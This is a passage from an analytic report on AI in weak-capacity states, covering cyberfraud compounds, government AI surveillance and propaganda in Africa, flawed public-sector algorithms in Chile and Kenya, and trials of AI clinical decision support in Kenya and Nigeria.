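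Fraud policing is partly a weakest-link problem. Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* describes syndicates expanding into the most remote and underprepared places as enforcement increases, and their move out of Cambodia follows the same pattern. If it were purely a weakest-link problem, every raid would only move the scam compounds elsewhere, and richer countries would do best to spend their money on the weakest police forces.

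Other countries' efforts still matter. Victims' banks can stop payments, and police can warn the public. Singapore's fraud losses fell in 2025, according to INTERPOL, although the scam compounds were still running. One year in one country proves little, but national defences would make no difference if protection depended only on the weakest state. The United States also seized bitcoins worth $14 billion in its case against the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, without controlling any of the territory involved. That was more than 3,000 times what the African operation recovered.

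Syndicates don't simply choose the weakest state, because they need internet access, airports, ways to launder money and protectors who keep their promises. A country in complete collapse can't offer these. Some of the survivors in OHCHR's study had worked in compounds in the United Arab Emirates, a rich and capable state. Moving an operation that employs thousands of people is expensive, so a raid disrupts the business for a while even if it eventually reopens. If operations become smaller, moving will become cheaper, and the problem will more closely resemble Hirshleifer's sea wall, where the lowest section determines how well everyone is protected.

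When every country's security depends on the least protected one, the obvious remedy is for richer countries to pay for that country's defences. INTERPOL (2026) announced in March that Britain is funding an INTERPOL task force to trace the leaders and money behind scam centres. That may work better than equipping the local police, at least in places where officers warn the centres before a raid.

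## Surveillance and propaganda by governments that face few checks

Police can also use new equipment against their own government's critics. At least 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI systems that track people and cars in public places. They include Nigeria and Zimbabwe, both on the World Bank's most recent fragility list.

A state without enough inspectors, judges or experience to regulate companies well can still buy such a system with a minister's approval and a loan. The supplier provides most of the equipment and expertise. In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, the digital rights researcher Wairagala Wakabi says Chinese companies sell packages of cameras, software, training and technical support, often with loans from Chinese state-linked banks. Semafor gives the example of a $250 million loan that a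 government might have to spend on Hikvision cameras and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services.

The loan makes up for weak fiscal capacity, and the supplier's engineers make up for weak administrative capacity. A government can't import an independent court or a free press in the same way, and a ruler who benefits from the cameras has little reason to create either. A small data protection office would also have to investigate the police, who are usually much more powerful. The purchase also leaves the government dependent on the supplier for maintenance and upgrades.

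### What the African studies found

The $2 billion figure comes from a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network. Wakabi co-edited it. According to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The $2 billion total is a minimum, because the researchers had no figures for two of the 11 countries and incomplete figures for the other nine.

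The country figures are also rough. An Institute of Development Studies opinion piece about an earlier study put Zambia's spending above $250 million, which would be more than Kenya's. The two studies may have counted different things.

Mauritius spent about $360 per resident on surveillance systems and Nigeria about $2. Mauritius has stronger institutions than most of the 11 countries, so weak capacity does not seem to be why governments buy these systems. It matters more after the purchase. Wakabi says none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance security against basic rights, and ADF Magazine reports that none gives citizens an adequate remedy when the system makes a mistake.

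According to Wakabi, authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use surveillance systems to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests end. In Mozambique, officials have reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries studied.

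These findings warrant some caution. The study's researchers are critics of surveillance, and the Open Society Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties, funded it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The lack of evidence that cameras reduce crime also doesn't show that they have no effect, because detecting a modest fall would take a careful comparison of similar districts with and without cameras. Governments that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on cameras could afford to make that comparison.

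Wakabi also says that activists now avoid protests because they fear that cameras will identify them. The World Bank treats the size of this "chilling effect" in low- and middle-income countries as an open question. It is hard to measure because people who stay home are hard to count.

At least 75 countries were using AI surveillance by 2019, many of them democracies. The World Bank is concerned that in weaker states, AI removes some of the old limits on watching people. Following a suspect used to take a team of officers and typically a warrant, which left documents a lawyer could challenge. Software can flag a person and trigger an investigation before any official has reviewed the case.

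### Does it suppress unrest?

The best measurement of how facial recognition helps a ruler comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts, including about 28,000 that security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition firms. When a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) had one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter.

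Measuring whether the purchases worked was harder. The police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this, since a storm can affect whether people come out to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They used it to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. Their main estimate was roughly:

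effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

Here *A* is the prefecture's stock of police facial recognition, in standard deviations above average. The effect was 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture one standard deviation above average.

When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition software made no difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. However, the data behind the main estimate are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a halving.

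Chinese police departments that bought surveillance technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That would appeal to a government short of police. But China has far better records to search than most weak-capacity states. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people.

The World Bank writes that surveillance technology suppresses later unrest in autocracies and weak democracies generally, but it cites only this study of China. A government that has cameras but no reliable register of faces may get results closer to those in the Chinese prefectures that had only cameras.

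### Who buys it

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215.

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Countries in the second group are poorer and buy less advanced technology of every kind, but they bought more surveillance AI relative to other advanced products, such as robots, than mature democracies did. They also made more deals with China, 2.2 per country compared with 1.6.

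The timing of imports is stronger evidence. Autocracies and weak democracies were about 7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when their unrest was one standard deviation higher, though the margin of error is wide. Their imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. Mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI when they had unrest.

Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the imports explain the difference, since a regime that is tightening control may buy cameras and rig elections for the same reason. The samples are small, and the main analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, which leaves out most of the weakest states.

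### Crime, missing people and systems that don't work

Surveillance systems also have legitimate uses. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists traffic management, water and health care among the services that come with smart-city projects. One Chinese product helps parents find lost children. Tony Roberts, who co-wrote the IDS study, accepts that watching terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified. A system that reads number plates could greatly help the police in a capital city with few detectives.

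However, catching criminals with cameras also takes officers to check the alerts. Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces a day, 10 of them belonging to wanted people. It recognises 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The police receive about 108 alerts a day, of which 8 are correct. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the work needs about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. A police force that can't spare them will either ignore the alerts or arrest people without checking the match.

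Intimidating opponents takes much less capacity. A typical African purchase is 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, which is too few to watch a city the size of Lagos but enough to cover the main square and the street outside an opposition party's office. The watchlist may include only a few hundred people, and officers may already know most of them. A wrong arrest undermines a criminal investigation, but it does little harm to a repressive ruler and may even frighten more people. Weak capacity is therefore likely to reduce the benefits of surveillance more than the abuse.

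### How Buenos Aires was caught

The city of Buenos Aires used facial recognition to find fugitives, and the law allowed searches only for people on an official fugitive list. Two Argentine civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system in court. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that in 2022, technical examinations ordered by the court found searches on more than 15,000 people not on the list, and a ruling declared the system unconstitutional.

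A court discovered the misuse after campaigners brought a case. The campaigners had no power to inspect the system themselves, and the court would not have looked without a complaint. The finding also depended on a law limiting whom the police could search for. Without that limit, the 15,000 searches would have broken no rule. Many of the African systems have no clear legal limits, so even a brave judge there might have little to enforce.

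Argentina needed a court that could compel the city to open its system, but like Nigeria and Kenya in the Meta and Worldcoin cases, it did not need an AI regulator. Some otherwise weak states may also have such a court. However, the remedy came only after the searches and could not undo them.

Citizens can also use AI to watch the state. In Ukraine, the campaign group Transparency International runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to flag suspicious government contracts. The World Bank credits it with helping to save billions of dollars since 2017. DOZORRO depends on Ukraine's public procurement system, so it would be of little use in a country that keeps its surveillance contracts secret.

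### Propaganda

AI has also made propaganda cheaper for the many governments that already produce it. By 2023, at least 16 countries had used generative AI to influence public debate, according to the World Bank, while at least 47 governments had deployed people to manipulate online discussion.

Tombe and Kilungu (2026) report in *Priorities for Africa* that during Kenya's June 2024 protests against a tax bill, networks of new accounts posted pro-government hashtags with identical text and AI-made images within minutes of one another. Some of the images showed protesters waving Russian flags, to suggest that foreigners were behind the unrest. Tombe and Kilungu attribute the campaign to the state, although matching posts are better evidence of coordination than of who paid for it.

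The protesters also used AI, both to build a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause and to translate their messages into local languages. A deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake) showed President William Ruto admitting that he had failed to rule the country. The government's older methods probably did more harm than its images. It ordered an internet shutdown, and Kenya's human rights commission recorded 82 detentions, with at least 29 people still missing in early 2025.

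After Ethiopia's government opened a huge dam on the Nile in September 2025, AI-made content praising the achievement spread in the country. Tombe and Kilungu interpret this content as state propaganda that served territorial ambitions.

Captain Ibrahim Traoré has led Burkina Faso's military government since he took power in a coup in September 2022. In 2025, AI-made songs and videos praising him spread widely on social media, some with the cloned voices of American stars. It is unclear how much of this the government organised. Few institutions were left to correct such material. The government had suspended the French broadcasters RFI and France 24, and it dissolved the electoral commission in July 2025.

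In civil wars and ethnic conflicts, AI has also done damage by selecting what people see. The World Bank cites findings that Facebook's algorithms helped amplify hate speech against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, and that platform algorithms spread inflammatory posts during Ethiopia's conflicts. Automated moderation is worse at catching such posts in languages like Burmese and Amharic, and it also removes more legitimate posts in those languages.

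### Who can correct a fake

Kenya has independent broadcasters that can report that a video of the president is fake. Where people trust neither the state broadcaster nor the electoral commission, an official denial may convince only those who already support the government. The government there can also dismiss a genuine video of soldiers killing civilians as AI-made, and nobody has enough authority to contradict it. Africa has 66 active fact-checking organisations, or one for every 23 million people, compared with one for every 5.4 million in Europe.

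Researchers know more about whether AI can persuade people than about whether it has changed the course of a crisis. The World Bank cites research in which language models were highly persuasive when they argued from factual claims, even if some of the claims were wrong. Other experiments found that using an opinionated model can shift the views people express. These effects are short-term, and someone who scrolls past an image of a protester with a Russian flag may react differently from someone reading an argument.

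In a South African trial, people who received fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months became better at spotting new misinformation, especially if the researchers paid them to read the messages. But accurate information can backfire. When researchers in Mexico gave voters unfavourable figures on how their local governments had handled COVID-19, the incumbents' share of the vote rose. Adding a short message against polarisation reversed the effect.

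## Errors in public-sector AI that go unnoticed

Governments also harm people with AI by accident, and then there may be no protest or court case to reveal it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of the auditing organisation Eticas, cite a list of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. For most of them, the researchers who compiled the list could not find out who ran the algorithm, whether it was still in use or whether anyone had evaluated it. A newer database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists more than 1,000 AI systems from 27 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

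Very few of these systems have had an independent audit, meaning a structured examination of a particular deployed system, with documented findings, by someone other than its developer or operator. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and no full audit from Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Three of the audits from India tested commercial face and speech recognition rather than anything a government was using. Amnesty International tried to audit software that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana and can affect who gets welfare, but could not get access to it.

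Eticas sells audits through a commercial arm, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. It may also have missed some reports, but even if it missed several dozen, most of the systems on these lists would still have had no outside check.

### A model that scores children

Eticas's most alarming audit was of a national system that scores children for the risk that someone will violate their rights. The international institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit, and Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings six years later without naming the country.

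The details closely match Chile's Child Alert System. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021) gives the same figures of 3.9 million children and 280 variables, and says officials talked about hiring Eticas to audit the system. The variables came from sources such as school records, the child protection agency and a register of households that have signed up to be considered for state benefits. The register covers nearly 75% of the population. Each month the system ranks children by risk, and local childhood offices use the list to decide which families to contact.

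The developers could not observe every violation of a child's rights, so they used a recorded event as a proxy. They tested five candidates and chose entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family, because the model could predict it best. The model was therefore trained to predict what the authorities had done in the past. A child whom nobody reported, or whom the agency had no room for, counts in the data as safe.

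According to Valderrama, the developers checked their scores against deaths. In one version of the model, the 5% of children with the highest scores included between 5% and 25% of those who died within two years, depending on age group. For four- and five-year-olds, the model did no better than picking children at random. This is a rough test because most child deaths are unrelated to abuse, but it suggests that a model can predict separation well and other kinds of harm much less well.

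### What an alert is worth

The model's headline score was an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who later entered a separation programme above a randomly chosen child who did not. A caseworker can't tell from it how many alerts will be right.

That depends on how rare the event is, and only about 3 children in every 1,000 entered such a programme. The system suggests an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and Eticas found that it detected 73% of the cases. For 100,000 children, this gives:

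| | Entered a separation programme | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

About 4% of the alerts are correct, assuming that the 73% detection rate applies when the system flags exactly the top 5%. Valderrama's account supports this assumption, since the developers measured detection rates of 69% to 78% at that cut-off for the version of the model that used all the variables.

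In general, the share of alerts that are right is:

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the share of children who will enter a programme, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of other children who get an alert, about 4.8%. If 10% of children entered a programme instead of 0.3%, and *d* and *f* stayed the same, 63% of the alerts would be right. The AUC could be 0.94 in both cases.

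The model is still far better than chance, because 5,000 children picked at random would include only 15 of the 300. An office that can visit only a few families has good reason to use its list. The guidelines give each case manager at least 40 cases at a time. If all 40 came from the model's alerts, about two of the children would be heading for separation. Some of the other 38 may need help for different reasons, in which case the 4% understates how useful the visits are.

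A false alert also does less harm here than in a system that cuts off benefits, because families can refuse the service. But a family that never asked for help may take the visit as an accusation. Valderrama found no procedure for correcting a false alert, other than the family refusing the assessment or the case manager closing the file.

The model's failure to flag 81 children is probably the greater danger. A caseworker who hears that the model is "94% accurate" and sees no alert would naturally conclude that the child is safe, but the model misses more than a quarter of the cases it is meant to find. Eticas recommended giving caseworkers the detection rate instead of the accuracy figure.

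### Children missing from the data

The model also scores children aged 16 and 17, although the developers left them out of its training and testing because they followed each child for two years and the protection agency's records stop at 18. They assumed that older teenagers faced risks similar to those at 14 and 15, but their method could not test this. The system also scores children with no information about their parents, whom the developers left out too.

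Missing records caused subtler problems. About 80% of the children had no entry in the risk data of the state's early-childhood programme. The developers filled such gaps with zeros, which also meant that a risk factor was absent. They added a marker for missing records, which reduced the confusion to some extent. Children who were citizens received high scores 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably in part because many migrant children have no national identity number and so leave few records. Migrant children may well be at greater risk than their scores suggest.

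The developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the variables, but indigenous children still received higher scores. The remaining variables evidently carried some of the same information, and leaving out the label only made the difference harder to monitor. Scores were also higher for children whose parents had less education and for those in poorer municipalities, so the model was partly detecting poverty.

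Chile is a high-income country with much better records than a typical state with weak capacity. Its experience shows that these errors can persist in a fairly capable government, but one audit is not enough to show that they are more common in weaker ones. A state without linked registers could not build this model.

Chile also had other ways to find the children the model missed. In November 2020, the model had identified about 57% of the children in the programme, and health services and local professionals had raised alerts for the rest. Outsiders could also request documents under Chile's transparency law, and Valderrama obtained some this way, although the ministry refused several requests. The country's transparency council later sent information requests to 18 institutions that might be using automated tools for benefits or services, and found gaps in what the public could learn,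 according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). In a state without these alerts and transparency checks, children the model missed would more often go unidentified.

### Finding the poor

Poorer countries more often use algorithms to decide who should get aid. Their usual tool is the proxy means test, which estimates how well off a household is from things an official can see or ask about, such as the roof, the number of rooms or whether the family owns a fridge. At least 50 low- and middle-income countries use such tests in social programmes, according to a 2018 count that *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites.

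Means tests are expensive because someone has to visit every household, so researchers have tried to replace them with mobile phone records. In Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country, the government and the charity GiveDirectly ran a cash transfer programme for the poorest 21% of 106,000 households. Researchers measured consumption in 5,000 households and used the results to build a phone model with more than 1,500 variables and a simpler means test based on household assets.

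The World Bank reports that the phone model found 32% of the poor households and the means test found 52%. A lottery would have found 21%. More than two-thirds of the money distributed by the phone model would have gone to ineligible households. Some poor families had no phone, and others often changed numbers.

The phone model was much cheaper than the means test, and money saved on surveys can go to families. If phone data cost nothing and accuracy stayed the same, the phone model would match the amount the means test delivered to the poor only if the means test used up about 38% of the programme's budget. Which method delivers more money to the poor therefore depends on the size of the transfers, though few governments would accept surveys that cost so much.

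Both methods would have produced a complete list of recipients, and the payments would have arrived. The researchers could tell that the phone model was missing most poor families only because they had visited 5,000 homes to measure consumption directly. A government that bought the phone model to avoid the cost of visiting households would probably skip that check as well.

Phone data has done better in some weaker states. Togo, a low-income country, used it with satellite images to choose who received emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic, and missed 4% to 21% fewer poor people than if it had chosen by area. In Afghanistan, a phone model had an AUC of 0.68 for identifying the poorest households, close to the 0.73 of an asset survey, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026). Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.78.

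In Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found that the method remained accurate if the programme assumed that households without a phone were among the poorest, but did badly otherwise. An official could set this rule in one line of a contract without realising that it might matter more than the choice of model.

Means tests have large errors too. iAfrica cites the researcher Stephen Kidd's estimates that similar schemes misidentified 90% of the intended beneficiaries in Rwanda and 82% in Indonesia. Kidd criticises the method, and error rates tend to look worse when a programme is meant for only a small share of the population. But the Bangladeshi test also missed nearly half of the poor, even though researchers supervised it closely.

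### Kenya's health premiums

In October 2024, Kenya began using a means test to set health insurance premiums. More than 80% of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector and have no payslip, so the Social Health Authority estimates their income from 43 variables and charges them 2.75% of it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, rebuilt the model with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, using the same national survey of 17,000 households. They found that the model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and underestimated it for more than 60% of the wealthiest.

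The survey included an elderly farmer and his wife who sometimes skipped meals. The rebuilt model would have charged them more than 2.5 times what they should pay, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had done a year of vocational school.

This pattern comes from linear regression, the method behind the model. When the variables explain only part of the differences between households, regression pulls its estimates towards the average. Roughly, for a household whose true consumption is *y*:

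average estimate = *μ* + *R*² × (*y* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of all households, *R*² is the share of the variation the model explains, and consumption is in logarithms. *R*² was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. A rural family that consumes half the typical amount would therefore be assessed, on average, at about 73% of the typical amount and pay 45% too much. A rural family that consumes twice the typical amount would pay about 31% too little. The overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so an official who checked only the average error would see nothing wrong.

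The old system was not necessarily fairer. Informal workers who joined it paid a flat fee, which is what the formula gives when *R*² is zero. A flat fee based on typical consumption would charge the poorer family twice its fair share. But joining used to be voluntary and is now compulsory. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the means test with alternatives. It also had to reconstruct the model without the authority's exact weights, so the real errors may differ somewhat.

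In Kenya, the government knew about the problem in advance. Just before the launch, IDinsight, a consultancy working for the authority, concluded that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that consultants considered the algorithm essentially unfixable, and that the government launched it anyway. Lighthouse Reports tested a more complicated model that IDinsight had suggested and found that it put 47% of households in the right band, compared with 54% for the simpler one.

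Africa Uncensored asked for the formula in August 2025, and the authority replied that November only because the ombudsman ordered it to. The public found out in May 2026, 19 months after the launch, when the journalists published their findings. A rural family overcharged by 45% for those 19 months would have overpaid by more than eight months of correct premiums.

The authority rejects the criticism and maintains that the tool is equitable and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* quotes it describing the method as "a globally recognised best practice". Many countries use the method, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy in Kenya. The authority could show how accurate the tool is by releasing the model's weights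 and comparing its estimates with a new survey.

### Who notices, and who hears the appeal

People complain about some errors much more than others. A pensioner whose payment stops will notice within a month. A family that an aid programme never selected may not know that it was eligible, and a wealthy family that pays too little has no reason to report it. A neglected child with a low risk score is unlikely to complain. A ministry that relies on complaints will therefore hear about wrongful cuts and excessive charges, but not about the people its system overlooked.

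People who know that a decision is wrong may still be unable to contest it. The World Bank points out that the law often entitles them to the information they would need, but many AI tools cannot supply it. Kenya's formula is simple enough to explain, but the authority has not disclosed how much each answer adds to the premium. The farmer would have no way to learn that his radio raised his premium, and the official at the counter might not know either.

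Responsibility for errors is also easy to pass on, because the agency can blame the supplier and the supplier can blame the data. A university in New Zealand helped develop Chile's model, so some of the people who understood it best were outside Chile.

Errors in public-sector AI can also go unnoticed in strong states. In the Netherlands, software the tax authority used to look for welfare fraud raised false suspicions about more than 26,000 people from 2015 to 2019, according to the World Bank, and people with migrant backgrounds were disproportionately affected. Some people lost their jobs or went bankrupt. The errors lasted for years, but a parliamentary inquiry eventually exposed what had gone wrong, and the government resigned in 2021.

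The World Bank expects errors in public-sector AI to last longer where institutions are weaker. It doesn't measure this, which would be hard to do because the longest-lasting errors are those nobody has found. But the reasoning is sound, because a weak state has fewer auditors and journalists to look for errors, and its courts are less able to order a remedy.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

An accurate AI system can also do no good if the government can't act on its predictions. One system that Eticas assessed for Germany's development agency uses machine learning to warn of landslides in Rwanda. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that a model like this is useful only to the extent that the state can get the warning from a dashboard to a village and rescue people there.

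The success rates of the steps multiply, as they do in the enforcement chain. Suppose a model predicts 90% of landslides, warnings reach 40% of at-risk households in time, and half of those have somewhere safe to go. Then 18% of at-risk households escape. Improving the model's accuracy to 99% would raise this to about 20%, while doubling the number of households warned in time would raise it to 36%. These numbers are invented, but a weak state is likely to have more room for improvement in the later steps than in the model.

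Governments can buy a better model more easily than they can build the capacity to act on its output, and suppliers can demonstrate the model. Chile's government put its child-risk model out to tender in 2018 but didn't set up the local offices that would act on its alerts until 2019. A weaker state could easily stop after buying the model. The World Bank gives examples of software that detects fictitious companies or illegal logging in the Amazon but has limited effect because enforcement agencies lack resources or the software doesn't fit into their work.

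When an AI system correctly predicts a disaster but the warning never reaches the people at risk, the failure is particularly hard to notice. The model's accuracy statistics may be excellent, and there would be no AI error to record in an incident database. If a landslide hits a village that never got the warning, survivors may not know that one was issued.

Some predictions are useful without much help from the state. Google's flood forecasts are free to use in 80 countries, many of them developing ones. In Telangana, giving farmers monsoon forecasts produced benefits more than half as large as those of large irrigation schemes, according to the World Bank, because farmers could change their own plans. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, used machine learning to manage its supply of essential medicines and increased access to them by 19%. A better distribution plan was enough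 because the country already had a supply chain to deliver the medicines.

Families living below an unstable slope can also leave without an official's help if a warning reaches them in a language they understand and they believe it. Many will stay if earlier warnings were false alarms or if leaving means abandoning their animals for the night.

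## Medical AI where clinicians and regulators are scarce

A diagnosis helps only if someone can act on it, and in many countries few people can. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the OECD average. Patients in Kenya mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. Reaching a clinic doesn't guarantee good care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system.

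A medical AI system can therefore look dangerous when compared with a perfect service but useful when compared with the care people now get, because the second comparison includes the mistakes it prevents as well as its harmful answers.

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and others, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits made in 2024 to Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, in which a language model had commented on the clinician's notes. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 visits (8.0%), all the risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version. If all these risks were equally serious, which is a big assumption, the tool removed 51 more than it added. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a test of how well AI sorts fever patients in Nigeria,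 cites the 7.8% but not the 8.0% when it lists the problems such tools have had in Africa.

### The Penda Health trial

Penda runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, works inside the clinics' electronic records. It sends what the clinician types, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model, then shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The clinician can ignore the advice.

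In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda published the first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al.). It covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI tool. Physicians judged the errors from the written records, so the study measured what clinicians wrote down more directly than what happened to patients.

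Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They gave 52 clinical officers the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and had 51 work without it. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six family physicians decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had been given the wrong drug.

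Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. This is weak evidence of a benefit because the estimated effect changed direction after the adjustment. The trial was also too small to detect anything less than a large improvement, since its design assumed that the tool would halve the failure rate. Measuring an effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

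The researchers found no harm that they could attribute to the tool, and reviewers linked none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to it. The panel also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of them, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5%, and the panel thought their response was justified in just 28.4%. Much good advice therefore had no effect, which may be one reason patients did no better.

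Fourteen days is also short enough that the results could miss some benefits and slow-acting harms. One clinical officer told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect if the tool hadn't double-checked her work. A missed heart defect might not cause any trouble within two weeks, so the results might not show the benefit of catching it.

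The model cost about four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. These figures exclude the cost of the record system and the staff who maintain it.

### Who was watching

Patients in the trial had far more protection than the law required. An ethics committee, two county governments and Kenya's science commission approved the trial. An independent safety board could recommend stopping it, and the researchers had to report any serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours. But the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices in Kenya, had decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. When a trial like this ends, the safety board's oversight and the phone calls to patients end too.

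Penda had other advantages over an ordinary clinic. It already used electronic records, its clinicians had worked with simpler computer reminders and an earlier AI assistant, and it regularly audits their work and gives them feedback. A rural public clinic may have a paper register and one health worker. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in such places because there is more to improve. That is plausible, but a study in Nigeria gives some reason to doubt it.

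### A stricter test in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026) tested AI advice with 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano in early 2025. These workers have a three-year diploma and are often the only provider in a rural public clinic. Each worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then got feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, so neither the worker's plan nor the AI's advice affected the patient's care. Afterwards the doctor rated the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

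The doctors found at least one error in 64% of the plans that workers wrote on their own. This probably overstates the workers' mistakes, since the doctors also had the laboratory results. With AI advice, the share fell by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. Workers with AI advice left out a necessary medicine slightly less often, and there was weak evidence that the AI prevented a few of the worst plans.

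Laboratory tests on the patients gave similar results. Workers had been ordering malaria tests for more than half of patients, although under 3% had malaria, and the AI led them to order fewer. But it also led them to order more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, without finding more cases of either.

The workers said after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. This problem also affects people with more training. In an experiment described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians answering questions about skin conditions also sometimes relied on the AI when it was wrong.

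Abaluck and colleagues also had academic physicians read the notes for 59 patients, chosen mostly because the treating doctor had rated a plan badly or seen a large change. The academics found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans and about 48% of the assisted ones, but the doctors who had met the same patients saw no clear improvement. The academics had more training and may have been better at recognising long-term risks such as high blood pressure. The AI may also have improved the paperwork more than the care. If so, the first Penda study, which relied on reviewers reading records, probably overstated the benefit.

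A language model has only the information the health worker typed in, so it can't take into account a symptom the worker never asked about. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between workers and doctors. Much better models have appeared since 2025 and might do more, but they would still need the missing information.

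### Images are easier

AI that reads medical images doesn't have this problem, because it works directly from the X-ray or the photograph of the eye. It also fills a more obvious gap, since the World Bank counts fewer than 1,000 radiologists in all low-income countries combined, about one per million people.

Some of the evidence on medical AI is encouraging. In Bangladesh, clinics that used AI to check for diabetic eye disease screened 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate AI reading of their eye images were 30.1% more likely to follow a referral than those who waited for a person to read them. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software for reading chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening, and several products have passed its independent tests.

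Good software can still add little in some settings. Health camps in Nigeria that added AI-read X-rays to symptom checks found only eight more tuberculosis cases, at a significantly higher cost.

### How little has been tested

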